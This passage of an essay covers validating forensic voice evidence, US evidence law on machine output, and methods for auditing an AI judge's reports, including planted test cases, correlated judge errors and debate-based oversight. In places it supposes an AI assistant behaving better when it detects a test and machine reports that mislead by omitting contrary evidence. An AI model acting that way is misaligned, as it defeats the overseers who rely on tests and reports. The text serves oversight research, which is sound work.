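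PCAST also set out how to report the results. If a study finds no errors in 100 independent tests, PCAST would tell a jury that the error rate could be as high as 3%, because a method that errs 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 100. With only ten tests, the rate could be as high as 26%.

PCAST would exclude inconclusive answers when calculating a false positive rate. If a method gives 990 inconclusive answers and ten false matches in 1,000 tests, PCAST would report a rate of 100%, because every definite answer was wrong. Including the inconclusive answers would give a rate of 1%.

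*A comment on the PCAST report* (Morrison, Kaye and colleagues, 2016) endorsed the call for realistic testing but objected to sorting evidence into matches and non-matches. Most forensic measurements vary continuously, and a threshold discards much of the information in them. Suppose a method has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. A match has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18, whether the score was barely above the threshold or far above it. A score just below the threshold has a ratio of 0.10 ÷ 0.95, or about 1 to 9.5 against a common source. A tiny difference in the measurement can therefore turn fairly good evidence for a common source into fairly good evidence against it.

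The two sides also treat weak methods differently. According to *The Source and Soundness of PCAST's 5% Rule* (2017), PCAST counts a method as unreliable if its false positive rate exceeds 5%, and explains little about where that figure comes from. The 2021 consensus would keep a weaker method if its ratios accurately reflected how weak it was.

Error rates are still worth reporting. In an experiment that PCAST cites, people acting as jurors thought that a qualified examiner would wrongly match two fingerprints only about once in 5.5 million comparisons. Reporting an error rate of one in several hundred would correct that belief directly. Error rates from realistic tests can also include mistakes such as swapped samples, which a ratio calculated from the measurements may not account for. PCAST notes that in DNA analysis such mistakes may be hundreds of times more common than coincidental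 matches.

Both sides want tests with known answers under realistic conditions, so their dispute is narrower than it first appears. If a method produces a continuous score, a calibrated ratio preserves more of the evidence, and an error rate is a useful check on how often the whole process fails. If an examiner gives only a verdict, there may be no score to calibrate. The insurer will need a threshold for deciding whether to act, but it can apply one after combining the ratio with the other evidence.

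The Department of Justice disagreed with PCAST more fundamentally. It announced that it would not follow the recommendations, and it later rejected the claim that only black-box studies can establish the validity of a subjective method. In an addendum to its report, PCAST maintained that researchers have to measure how often examiners get the right answer. PCAST has the stronger argument when nobody can inspect the steps that lead to a verdict, as with an examiner's overall impression or a language model's score.

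The international standard ISO 21043-4 (ISO, 2025), published in June 2025, sets requirements both for opinions that come directly from human judgment and for those that come from statistical models. In November 2025, *A response to EA-4/23 INF:2025* (2025) warned that separate European guidance for accredited laboratories would lead them to give courts misleading statements. European Accreditation (2025) now refers forensic laboratories to ISO 21043-4 in a version of that guidance dated January 2026.

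### What carries over to reports on AI behavior

An overseer can treat a judge's verdict as evidence with a likelihood ratio. In the invented figures for the cancellation line, the judge catches 75% of bad calls and wrongly flags 2% of the others, so a flag has a ratio of 0.75 ÷ 0.02 = 37.5. That is quite strong evidence, but bad calls are so rare that only about one flag in 14 is right. A pass has a ratio of 0.25 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.26, so it lowers the probability of pressure to about a quarter of what it was.

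These ratios are valid only for calls like the ones in the test. If the insurer validated the judge on calm callers, it would need a new test before relying on the judge's reports about distressed ones. It should also keep the test calls separate from those used to improve the judge's instructions, for the same reason that Weber and colleagues separated their speakers. A test on 50 calls is far too small to support a judge's stated confidence of 99.9%.

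Known answers are harder to get than in voice comparison, because people may disagree about whether a voice was pressing. Some of the judge's apparent errors could be errors in the labels, which would limit how accurately anyone could measure its performance.

The main difference is that an AI model may change between the test and its use. Voice comparison programs change too, but a laboratory can keep using the version it validated. An insurer that rents an AI judge over the internet may not be able to, and a new version could have different error rates even if its reports look the same. Changing the assistant can also invalidate the test, because the judge may never have been given recordings of the new voice or the new way of pressuring callers.

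A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Voice comparison software calculates a score from two recordings and can't take into account whether someone is checking the answer. A conversational assistant responds to what the caller says, and a staged call might contain clues such as a scripted story or an actor's unconvincing tears. If the assistant is gentler when a call seems staged, the insurer could test it on thousands of staged calls and still underestimate how often it presses real customers.

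## What courts require before they admit expert and machine evidence

Suppose the caller sues the insurer over the cancellation call, and the insurer offers as evidence a report in which its machine judge found no pressure. In a US court, the trial judge must first decide whether the jury may see the report. American judges have made such decisions about scientific evidence for a century, and they developed some of the rules in cases about voiceprints.

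### General acceptance

In 1922 a man on trial for murder in Washington, D.C., wanted to call an expert who had measured his blood pressure during questioning and believed the readings showed he was telling the truth. The trial judge refused, and the appeals court upheld that decision in *Frye v. United States* (1923). It held that a method must have gained "general acceptance" in its field.

Under this test, a judge has to find out what the relevant scientists think of the method but doesn't need to understand it. The difficulty is deciding which scientists are relevant. Almost all voiceprint examiners accepted voiceprints, while specialists in acoustics and phonetics were divided, so a court could admit or exclude voiceprint evidence depending on whose opinions it chose to count.

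In 1972, the trial court in the Raymond case put the margin of error for voiceprint evidence at about 2% and admitted it. In *United States v. Addison* (1974), the appeals court that had decided *Frye* called this a mistake, though it upheld the convictions on other grounds. It worried that jurors would credit scientific proof with "mystic infallibility." In *People v. Kelly* (1976), Ernest Nash, the Michigan police examiner, was the only expert to tell the California courts that scientists accepted voiceprints. The state's supreme court doubted that a man who had built his career on the method could impartially report other scientists' views of it. Maryland's highest court also rejected voiceprints and overturned James Reed's conviction.

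Many other courts admitted voiceprint evidence. Morrison and Thompson count 22 published rulings for admission and 15 against between 1967 and 1999. That tally probably understates how often juries heard it, because a court has little reason to publish a ruling when nobody objects.

### Testing and error rates

The US Supreme Court replaced *Frye* in the federal courts with *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a suit by two families who blamed a nausea drug for birth defects. Trial judges now had to assess the method themselves. The Court suggested that they consider:

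- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
- whether other scientists have reviewed it and journals have published it
- its known or potential error rate, and any standards that control how people use it
- whether the field generally accepts it

No single factor is decisive, and the evidence must also fit the question in the case. In 1999 the Court extended the judge's duty to experts who rely on experience or technical skill. Most states have since adopted a similar standard, though a few, including New York and Illinois, still use *Frye*.

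The Court illustrated the factor about error rates and standards with two appeals rulings on voiceprints. Both had upheld the evidence, and one had relied partly on a standard from the examiners' own professional association. The Court did not set a maximum error rate, and its list does not specify how closely a test must resemble the case. A voiceprint examiner could therefore cite Tosi's 6% as a known error rate, although nobody had measured the rate for frightened callers or disguised voices.

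The new test left courts room to disagree about voiceprints. In *State v. Coon* (1999), Alaska's supreme court replaced *Frye* with *Daubert* and upheld the use of voiceprints. In *United States v. Angleton* (2003), a federal judge in Houston applied *Daubert* and excluded a defense expert's voiceprint testimony. Prosecutors said that Robert Angleton's voice was on a recording of two men planning a murder, and the expert would have testified that it wasn't. The judge found the method's error rate too uncertain and its scientific support too weak.

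The main studies of voiceprints were more than twenty years old by then, so new science doesn't explain why the two rulings differed. The objection in *Angleton* may have succeeded partly because it came from the US government, which could pay for its own experts.

### Rule 702 and a standard that judges overlooked

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert witnesses, and since 2000 it has included a version of the *Daubert* standard. The expert's knowledge must help the jury, the testimony must rest on sufficient facts or data and come from reliable methods, and the expert must have applied those methods reliably to the case.

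An amendment in December 2023 added that the side offering the expert must show the judge that each of these requirements is more likely than not met. It also tightened the last requirement, so that the opinion itself must reflect a reliable application of the method. An expert with a sound method can fail this requirement by claiming more than the method supports, for example by calling a voiceprint match certain.

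The Supreme Court had already applied the "more likely than not" standard to questions of admissibility in 1987. But according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, many courts had treated Rule 702's requirements as matters for the jury to weigh. A judge who does this admits a doubtful method and leaves the other side to criticize it. The committee now proposes to write the standard into the general rule on admissibility as well, partly because some people argue that every future amendment will otherwise have to repeat it.

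### The automatic method that never got a ruling

Voice comparison software should be easier to assess under *Daubert* than an examiner's opinion, because researchers can test it on thousands of pairs of recordings. In 2015, a federal court in Brooklyn held a hearing in *United States v. Ahmed* on whether to admit testimony that used such software. The defendants pleaded guilty before the judge ruled, so the hearing set no precedent.

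A judge facing the same question now could ask for a validation like the one by Weber and colleagues, with speakers and phone lines similar to those in the case. The hardest part would still be deciding whether the test recordings were similar enough, which no error rate can show.

Rule 901 also offers an easier way to get a voice identification before a jury, because a witness who has heard someone speak, even on a recording, can identify that person's voice without being an expert. A prosecutor who lost a hearing over software could call a police officer who had listened to the suspect, and nobody would have to measure the officer's error rate. Software therefore faces stricter rules even though there is better evidence about its accuracy. Every listener Basu and colleagues tested did worse than an automatic system on their main measure.

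### Machine output with no expert

The insurer could similarly try to avoid Rule 702 by having a clerk print the machine judge's report and certify that the computer produced it, without calling an expert. Rule 702 covers testimony by expert witnesses, and the committee thinks it is unclear whether the rule applies when no expert testifies. The rule against hearsay, which restricts secondhand statements, probably wouldn't help the caller either. Its usual remedy is to cross-examine the speaker in court, which isn't possible with a program.

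In May 2025 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) recommended publishing a new Rule 707 for comment to close this gap. The rule would apply Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert, if the same conclusion would count as expert testimony coming from a person. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments.

The committee received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the draft as it stood, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule, saying that AI output often works like expert testimony. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already offering such output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

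Many critics objected to the wording because "machine-generated" could cover a fax or an email, and it was unclear what counted as a simple instrument. Others wanted standards written for machines, not adapted from those for human experts. The committee's adviser, the law professor Daniel Capra, thought separate standards would cause trouble whenever an expert relied on AI, because a court would have to apply both sets to the same testimony.

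A more basic objection was that the rule could backfire. The Washington Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, argued in a filing summarized in its *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) that the text would let in more unreliable testimony. Several commenters feared that a rule for AI evidence without an expert would show parties how to leave the expert out. This seems a fair criticism of the first draft, because a judge who might have insisted on an expert could have read the draft as permission not to.

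The Justice Department wanted no rule. Its representative told the committee that the problem had yet to appear in court and that judges could already demand an expert. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, replied that defenders were already seeing this evidence. She distinguished software that copies the contents of a phone from an AI tool that identifies patterns or infers relationships in the copy. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since prosecutors offer much of this evidence and defenders have to answer it. But the defenders' claim is easier to check, because a few real cases would establish it, and the committee's papers include examples.

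### The revised draft

On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to advance the rule. It preferred a revised version but chose to have technical experts and lawyers examine it in the autumn before publishing it again. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) said any such rule was more than three years away at the earliest, and suggested that the wait might show whether courts need one.

The revised draft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of machine-generated evidence and drops the exception for simple instruments. It sets out Rule 702's requirements in full and makes a party give the other side fair notice. The biggest change is that a party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, though in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

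An explanatory note lists what judges should consider. The insurer would have trouble with most of it:

| What the draft note tells judges to consider | The insurer's likely difficulty |
|---|---|
| Whether the training data represent the people in the case | The insurer rents its machine judge and may not know what the vendor trained it on |
| Whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances | A test on calm callers would not cover a crying one |
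| What records the system keeps or deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce the output | The vendor may have replaced the model since the call |
| Whether independent evaluators and the other side have access to the system | The vendor's contract may forbid it |
| Whether the other side knows enough about how and why the system works | The report's stated reasons may not be what led to the verdict |

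Checking Kersta's figures against this list would have revealed their main weakness, which is that they came from an easier task than the one detectives faced. The list is also close to the 2021 consensus on validating voice comparison.

The note is less convincing on explanations. Under it, judges should usually find a method unreliable if nobody can explain how the system reached its result, unless validation studies show a low error rate. That exception is likely to matter a great deal, because nobody can fully explain how a large neural network reaches its results. But vendors could offer explanations instead of tests. The explanations from UniSRM, one of the machine judges that Huo and colleagues studied, almost never mentioned the silence that was changing its verdicts, but their remarks about naturalness might well satisfy a court.

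The draft rule may also not cover transcripts, the most common machine report on speech. It applies only to output that would be expert testimony if a person gave it, and a person who types up a clear phone call is not usually giving an expert opinion. The rule would probably cover the machine judge's finding of "no pressure" but might not cover the transcript with an invented "okay".

Even if the insurer's report met every requirement, the jury might hear it without an expert present. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, Lawyers for Civil Justice asked the committee to consider whether anyone can meaningfully test such evidence at trial. The draft note acknowledges this problem and suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it, which helps only if jurors can follow the warning.

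### Fabricated recordings and the October meeting

The committee is also considering a rule for recordings that may be fake. At present, a party offering a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine, and testimony from a witness who recognizes the voice is often enough. Under a working draft of Rule 901(c), a party who claimed that a recording was an AI fake would first have to produce evidence of fabrication. The party offering the recording would then have to convince the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. According to the draft note, a witness's recognition of the voice would normally no longer be enough, since a good fake can fool someone who knows the speaker.

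Only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey in early 2026 reported a challenge to evidence as a deepfake. That count leaves out fakes that nobody questioned. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an informant in Texas gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to another person's indictment, and that the committee learned of it because one judge mentioned it in the survey. Nobody has established that AI produced the material.

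The committee's October 15 meeting in Boston began with a panel on deepfakes. OpenAI's policy counsel told the committee that she did not expect science to provide a way to detect AI images. Capra had already suggested eight kinds of evidence that could justify an inquiry, such as inconsistent timestamps, gaps in the record of who held the file, and a missing original. By Brinsa's count, at most two of the eight concern anything a person could see or hear in the recording. This gives the insurer a reason to keep the original audio and a log of everyone who handled it.

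Soon afterward, both rules looked unlikely to be adopted. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's work on AI. It attributed the trouble to the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and disagreement over how to define AI.

### Police transcripts in Australia

Australian courts have a more relaxed rule for poor-quality covert recordings. A detective who has listened to one many times may supply a transcript as an "ad hoc expert", someone whose only expertise is familiarity with that recording. The judge tells jurors to rely on what they hear, because the sound is the evidence and the transcript is only an aid.

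Research on priming undermines both parts of this arrangement. In Clements's study, replaying a recording made listeners more likely to accept phrases that nobody had spoken, so the repeated listening that qualifies the detective may also entrench a mistake. Jurors who have read the transcript cannot then listen to the recording without being influenced by it.

In 2017 Australian linguistics organizations called on the country's judges to reform the practice. Fraser and others want independent specialists to transcribe such recordings, at first without any background information. The jury would get no transcript of words that can't be made out reliably. This would cost more, and it could deprive juries of some correct transcripts, because detectives often know names and slang that help them understand a bad recording. Under the linguists' plan, the transcriber would therefore get such facts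 after the first attempt.

Courts in the United States also give juries transcripts as aids to listening, and the *Daubert* standard would not automatically ensure that these transcripts are reliable. If both sides accept a transcript, the court may never test its reliability, even if both sides have misheard the same phrase.

### England regulates the laboratory

England and Wales have concentrated on the people who do forensic work. In 2011 the Law Commission, an official body that advises on law reform, proposed a statutory reliability test for expert evidence in criminal trials. The government declined to legislate, and the criminal courts adopted similar factors as guidance instead. The Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 then gave a regulator legal powers over forensic providers, and a binding code of practice took effect in October 2023. A court can consider a breach of the code, but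 a breach does not automatically exclude the evidence.

Regulation of this kind can cover work that never comes before a trial judge. It does less for transcripts, because typing up a police interview ordinarily counts as clerical work. Yet English courts often read out the written record of an interview instead of playing the recording. In 2025, a House of Lords committee took evidence on the use of transcripts in the criminal courts, including Harrington's examples of machine errors that could turn a denial into a confession.

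English judges have sometimes set sensible conditions for voice recognition evidence themselves. In *R v Flynn* (2008), the Court of Appeal quashed convictions that depended partly on police officers recognizing voices in a poor covert recording. It advised that an officer trying to recognize voices should not receive a transcript that already names the speakers, so that the officer listens without being told who is speaking.

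English law on computer evidence went in the opposite direction from proposed Rule 707. Until 1999, anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal case had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts went back to presuming that a computer worked unless someone produced evidence that it hadn't. The Post Office used figures from Horizon, its faulty accounting system, to prosecute hundreds of people who ran its branches. Defendants could rarely rebut the presumption because the Post Office and its supplier held the records that would have revealed the faults. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption.

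A caller who disputes the insurer's transcript would be in a similar position if the insurer kept only the text.

### Keeping the first draft

Some American states regulate police reports written with AI. Under California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, a police department that uses AI to write a report must say so on the report. It must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the final version, and record which officer used the software and which footage the software drew on. The officer must sign the report to confirm that it is accurate. Utah's 2025 law also requires disclosure and an officer's certification, but it does not require departments to keep the first draft.

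If a signed report states that a driver said "I know", a defense lawyer can use the program's original draft to learn whether the officer wrote those words or accepted them from the program. Drafts from many reports would also show how often officers correct anything. An officer who has signed a hundred drafts without a change probably wasn't checking them closely, though it's possible that none needed correcting. Draft One, the program that Summit County tested, did not keep its original draft, so a California department could not lawfully use it that way.

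The recording is still needed to show whether either version is true. But keeping the draft doesn't require a trial judge's help, and it covers reports that no jury will see. Prosecutors use police reports to decide whom to charge, and most American criminal cases then end in a guilty plea, as *Ahmed* did.

### Did the rules change what courts do?

*Daubert* and Rule 702 have clearly changed the questions that judges ask, but it is much less certain whether they have changed the rulings. In *Does Frye or Daubert Matter?* (2005), Cheng and Yoon reasoned that if one test were stricter, defendants in injury suits would try to move their cases to courts that used it. They found no sign that the choice of test made a difference. Their measure was indirect and covered only civil cases, but voiceprints fit the same pattern, because courts both admitted and excluded them under each test.

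One likely reason is that many judges lack the training to apply the tests. Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues surveyed 400 state trial judges for *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001) and asked them to explain the *Daubert* factors. They judged that only 4% clearly understood error rates. The survey is old, and judges have had more training since, but it makes the 2% figure in *Raymond* less surprising. A number from a large study looks scientific, and a judge has to know some statistics to notice that it measures something other than what the court needs to know. Precedent makes this worse, because once one court has admitted a method, the next can cite that decision instead of examining the evidence.

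The case for having judges screen evidence anyway is that jurors are in a worse position to assess it. Jurors usually decide one case, while a judge can learn from many. They may also greatly overestimate the accuracy of forensic methods, like the mock jurors who thought fingerprint examiners made one false match in millions. Jurors can also find some evidence hard to disregard once they have heard it. If Fraser and colleagues' experiment with the Bain recording is a good guide, leaving out the four disputed seconds protected the jury at Bain's retrial far better than a warning from the judge would have.

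I find this argument persuasive for exclusion in clear cases, and weaker as a reason to trust whatever a judge admits.

A judge who admits evidence has found it reliable enough for a jury to consider, based on what the two sides chose to present in that case. The ruling does not certify the method for other cases. Voiceprint examiners still cited favorable rulings as support for their method, and a vendor could do the same for a machine judge. The insurer should instead ask for the test results that the court received, and find out whether anyone with the money and expertise to challenge them tried to do so.

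## How an overseer can test a machine report

The insurer can find out for itself how well its judge works on its own calls. Suppose the judge has cleared 100,000 calls on the cancellation line, meaning that it found no pressure in them. Six checks can test that result:

| Check | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the raw signal | Original audio, software versions, instructions, first drafts | Something to compare every report with |
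| Cold listening | A random sample of the cleared calls | An upper limit on the share of bad calls among them |
| Planted cases | Recordings with known answers | The share of bad calls that the judge and the listeners catch |
| Counterfactual pairs | The same words in two deliveries | Whether the verdict depends on the voice |
| A second instrument | The same calls, examined in a different way | Calls that the judge should have flagged |
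| Verified excerpts | The times and words that a report cites | Whether the cited sound is there |

### Keeping the recording

Every other check depends on the original audio. The insurer should store each speaker's audio on a separate channel, before any software removes silence or cleans up noise. It should also keep the judge's version and instructions, because a verdict is hard to investigate if nobody can reproduce it. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file, lets someone show that the file hasn't changed since the insurer stored it.

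A checksum can't show that the archive of calls was complete in the first place. If some callers refuse recording, or a fault loses the longest calls, those calls will be missing even when every remaining recording is intact. The insurer should therefore compare the number of recordings with the phone company's count of calls.

### Listening to calls that the judge cleared

Reviewers tend to spend their time on flagged calls, where they can find false alarms but not misses. To find misses, someone has to listen to a random sample of the calls the machine cleared.

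Suppose reviewers listen to 600 of the 100,000 and find nothing wrong. Let p be the share of cleared calls that are bad, s the chance that a reviewer catches a bad call, and n the number of calls in the sample. Each call then has a p × s chance of producing a finding, and the chance that the whole sample produces none is

(1 − p × s)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. When p × s is small, the expression is close to e raised to the power −(n × p × s), and e⁻³ is about 0.05. So n × p × s = 3, which gives

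upper bound on p = 3 / (n × s)

The same clean sample of 600 supports very different conclusions, depending on who listened:

| Share of bad calls the listener catches | Upper bound | Bad calls among 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5% | 500 |
| 70% | 0.71% | 710 |
| 35% | 1.4% | 1,400 |

These figures are ceilings, so the true rate could be zero. If the reviewers find one bad call, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the ceiling for a listener who catches 70% of bad calls rises to 1.1%.

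A detection rate of 35% is believable. In the experiment that Harrington describes, only 40% of participants corrected a plausible error in a transcript. Overseers usually report "600 calls checked, no problems found", which implicitly assumes that the listener catches every problem.

The reviewers should listen to the audio before they read a transcript, since the transcript can change what they hear. *Afrispeech Semantics* (2026), a test of how well models reason about accented speech, similarly required the annotators who checked its questions to hear the whole clip, pauses included, before they read the statement they were judging. Two people assessed each statement, and a third helped settle disagreements.

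Reviewers also shouldn't know which calls the judge has cleared, because they may listen less carefully if they expect to find nothing. Mixing in some flagged calls would hide which ones were cleared. The formula requires a random sample, so the overseer can't just use the first 600 calls on a Monday morning.

### Planted cases

The insurer can measure s with planted cases, which are recordings with known answers that it slips into the reviewers' normal work. Because its assistant has a synthetic voice, the insurer can take an ordinary call and replace the assistant's lines with the same words spoken faster and over the caller. The insurer then knows that the assistant interrupts in that recording, so nobody has to judge it by ear.

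The reviewers should be tested on planted cases that the judge cleared, because the bad calls among the cleared ones are those the judge missed, and they may be subtler than average. Suppose the insurer makes 200 planted cases, and the judge flags 150 and clears 50. The judge's miss rate is 25%. If the reviewers catch 35 of the 50 cleared cases, s is 70%.

Fifty cases give a 95% range of roughly 55% to 82%. A cautious overseer would use 55%, which raises the upper limit on bad calls from 710 to about 910.

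The overall catch rate can also be much higher than the rate for one kind of problem. Suppose 25 of the 50 planted cases contain loud interruptions and the other 25 contain a hurried voice, and reviewers catch 24 of the first group and 11 of the second. The overall rate is still 70%, but the rate for hurried voices is 44%, and the ceiling for hurried calls is about 1.1%. The insurer should therefore report s separately for each kind of problem.

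Planted cases work only if they resemble real ones. An obvious edit can reveal that a call is a test. Old calls that several reviewers confirmed as bad are more realistic, but somebody noticed them, so they may be easier to catch than the calls that everyone missed. No set of planted cases can measure how well reviewers catch a form of pressure that the insurer hasn't thought of.

### Changing the sound

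The insurer can test the judge with counterfactual pairs, which are recordings of the same words delivered differently. It gives the judge one recording at a time, as Miller and colleagues did in their pointwise test, and checks whether the verdict changes with the delivery. If the verdict doesn't change, the judge's "no pressure" is evidence only about the words.

A model's verdict may depend on the wrong sound even if it changes when the audio is edited. *Right Answers, Inconsistent Evidence* (2026) tests for this by removing one sound at a time from a recording that mixes several. In one example, Qwen3-Omni-30B correctly reported a creaking door in a clip that also contained footsteps. Its score for "present" was 3.63, where anything above zero means yes. Removing the creak lowered the score only to 2.87, so the model still reported the creak. Removing the footsteps instead lowered it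 to 0.88, although the creak was still in the clip.

If the caller and the assistant are recorded on separate channels, the insurer could run a similar test by muting the caller. Muting the sobbing doesn't change the assistant's speaking rate. If the judge reports a rushed voice only when the crying is audible, it may be reacting to the caller's distress instead of the assistant's pace. This test doesn't work for interruptions, because detecting them requires both channels.

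### When two machines make the same mistake

Adding a second judge reduces misses less when both judges tend to miss the same calls. If each judge misses 10% of bad calls and their errors are independent, both will miss only 1% of bad calls. But if the second judge also misses half the calls that the first misses, both will miss 5%.

Machine judges share many of their errors. Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gave nine language models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. Some questions were ambiguous, but differences in difficulty explained little of the overlap.

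Kohli converts the overlap into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Nine judges whose errors have an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time, which is good but far from the near certainty that nine independent votes would provide.

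Choosing judges from different companies may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and that neither model family nor prompt style simply explained their shared errors.

These studies used text, but Colonel, Katzman and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with real audio in *Role-guided Speaker Deletion Verification in Clinical Psychiatry Speech Recordings*. They used software to silence either the clinician or the patient in 48 recordings, and people marked the speech it failed to remove. Four models then searched for this leftover speech in 20-second stretches of transcript. Each missed between 29.5% and 37.3% of the passages. All four missed the same 19.9%, compared with about 1.1% if their errors had been independent. One likely reason is that they all read the same transcript, so none of them had access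 to words missing from it.

Fourteen combinations of model and input that used a transcript, some of them with audio as well, together missed 13.0% of the passages. Adding two combinations that used only audio reduced this to 8.7%, but the share of alarms that were correct fell from 33.0% to 20.5%. Some of the extra catches may have been luck, because models that flag so much will sometimes flag a real passage by accident.

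A model that accepts audio may make the same mistakes as one that reads a transcript. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared the audio-language model Ultravox with a pipeline in which Whisper transcribed the speech and Ultravox's own language model read the transcript. When both got a news topic wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. For emotion, the figure was 68%, compared with 17% by chance. An overseer who used both systems would therefore have only slightly more than one independent check.

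For the cancellation line, a better second instrument would be software that measures how often the assistant starts before the caller finishes, and how fast it talks. This software doesn't need a language model, and its errors come from different causes, such as one voice leaking into the other channel. Measurements can also correct a judge's habits. Huo and colleagues found that people called two clips a tie in 55.1% of their judgments, compared with 19.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap narrowed when the researchers gave Gemini their screened measurements as hints.

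The insurer also needs an instrument that works under its own conditions. In Billa's study, Gemini 2.0 Flash was 2.0 points better than a Whisper pipeline at classifying the sentiment of clean speech, but 5.6 points worse when background voices were as loud as the speaker.

A majority vote usually loses the benefit of a second instrument. In *AT-ADD* (2026), a competition for detecting fake audio, the systems made fairly different mistakes. When two systems were compared, both were wrong on only 24% to 46% of the recordings that at least one of them got wrong. Yet a vote among the top three scored 89.9%, while the best system alone scored 90.7%, because the two weaker systems could outvote it. To reduce misses, the insurer should send a call to a person if either instrument flags it, and count how many planted cases both instruments miss.

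### Checking an excerpt against the recording

A report may cite the wrong times. *ReListen* (2026) tested a method in which an audio-language model searches hour-long recordings in 20-second windows and scores each window by how much it helps answer a question. The average overlap with the correct passage was 47.7 on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. A ten-second excerpt that starts about three and a half seconds late would score about that, but a mix of close matches and complete misses could produce the same average. Colonel and colleagues found that models working from audio alone gave inconsistent times for the same passage when it appeared in overlapping windows.

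The reviewer should therefore play a few seconds of audio before and after the excerpt. This also provides context, since an excerpt that begins just after the assistant interrupts someone will make it sound patient.

Checking the excerpt only against a transcript can lead an overseer to reject good evidence. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026) describes a listening check of 12 test recordings in which the answer had seemed to be missing, based on an automatic check of the transcripts. In eight of them, the answer was clearly audible, but the speech recognizer had garbled a name, in one case writing "Ontario" for "Monterey".

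Software can't yet take over the job of testing machine reports. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) tested how well models find errors in step-by-step reasoning about audio. Newer models did substantially better than older ones, and Gemini-3-Flash did best, but there was still plenty of room for improvement.

A report can quote a recording accurately and still mislead by leaving out evidence against its conclusion. For example, a report that an AI assistant put no pressure on someone during a call might quote the assistant's kindest sentence, with the correct wording and timestamp, but omit the four times it interrupted them. One remedy is to have a second system look for contrary evidence that the first left out.

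### Debate with verified quotations

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 as a way to supervise AI, two systems argue for opposing answers, and a less capable or less informed judge decides between them. Each system has an incentive to expose what the other distorts or omits.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea with people. The judge had to answer a hard question about a science fiction story without reading the story. Two debaters who could read it defended different answers, one of them correct. They could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. For comparison, some judges instead consulted a single adviser, who defended the wrong answer half the time.

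Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after consulting one adviser, although the debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. In 52% of the wrong decisions with one adviser, the adviser was dishonest and the judge failed to draw out the key evidence. An overseer who reads a single machine report, with excerpts the machine selected, is in much the same position as the judge with one adviser.

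Debate depends on the honest debater's skill. In 46% of the wrong decisions after a debate, the honest debater had not presented important evidence when it was needed. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than a single adviser.

Stronger model debaters got better results a few months later. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used similar stories and a tool that marked a quotation as verified only if it exactly matched the text. The judges were told to trust only verified quotations. These were the results with GPT-4-Turbo as debater and adviser:

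| What the judge received | Language model as judge | Person as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

Much of the benefit came from the quotations. Without them, the model judge was less accurate because the debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. Quotations alone worked better than quotations with arguments. Khan and colleagues warn that their results apply only where debaters can provide verified evidence, because a dishonest debater could otherwise invent a different story.

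Later experiments show when debate is likely to help. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) compared tasks with and without a source hidden from the judge. When nothing was hidden, debate had no consistent advantage over having the judge answer directly. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let judges see the whole problem, in code or logic, and added a critic. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the judge did less checking when there was a critic and treated the objections as evidence in themselves. A single critique provided most of the benefit, so a long exchange may not be worthwhile.

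People may gain more from debate than weaker models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about unfamiliar technologies, with no hidden source. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but did not improve with a single adviser. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

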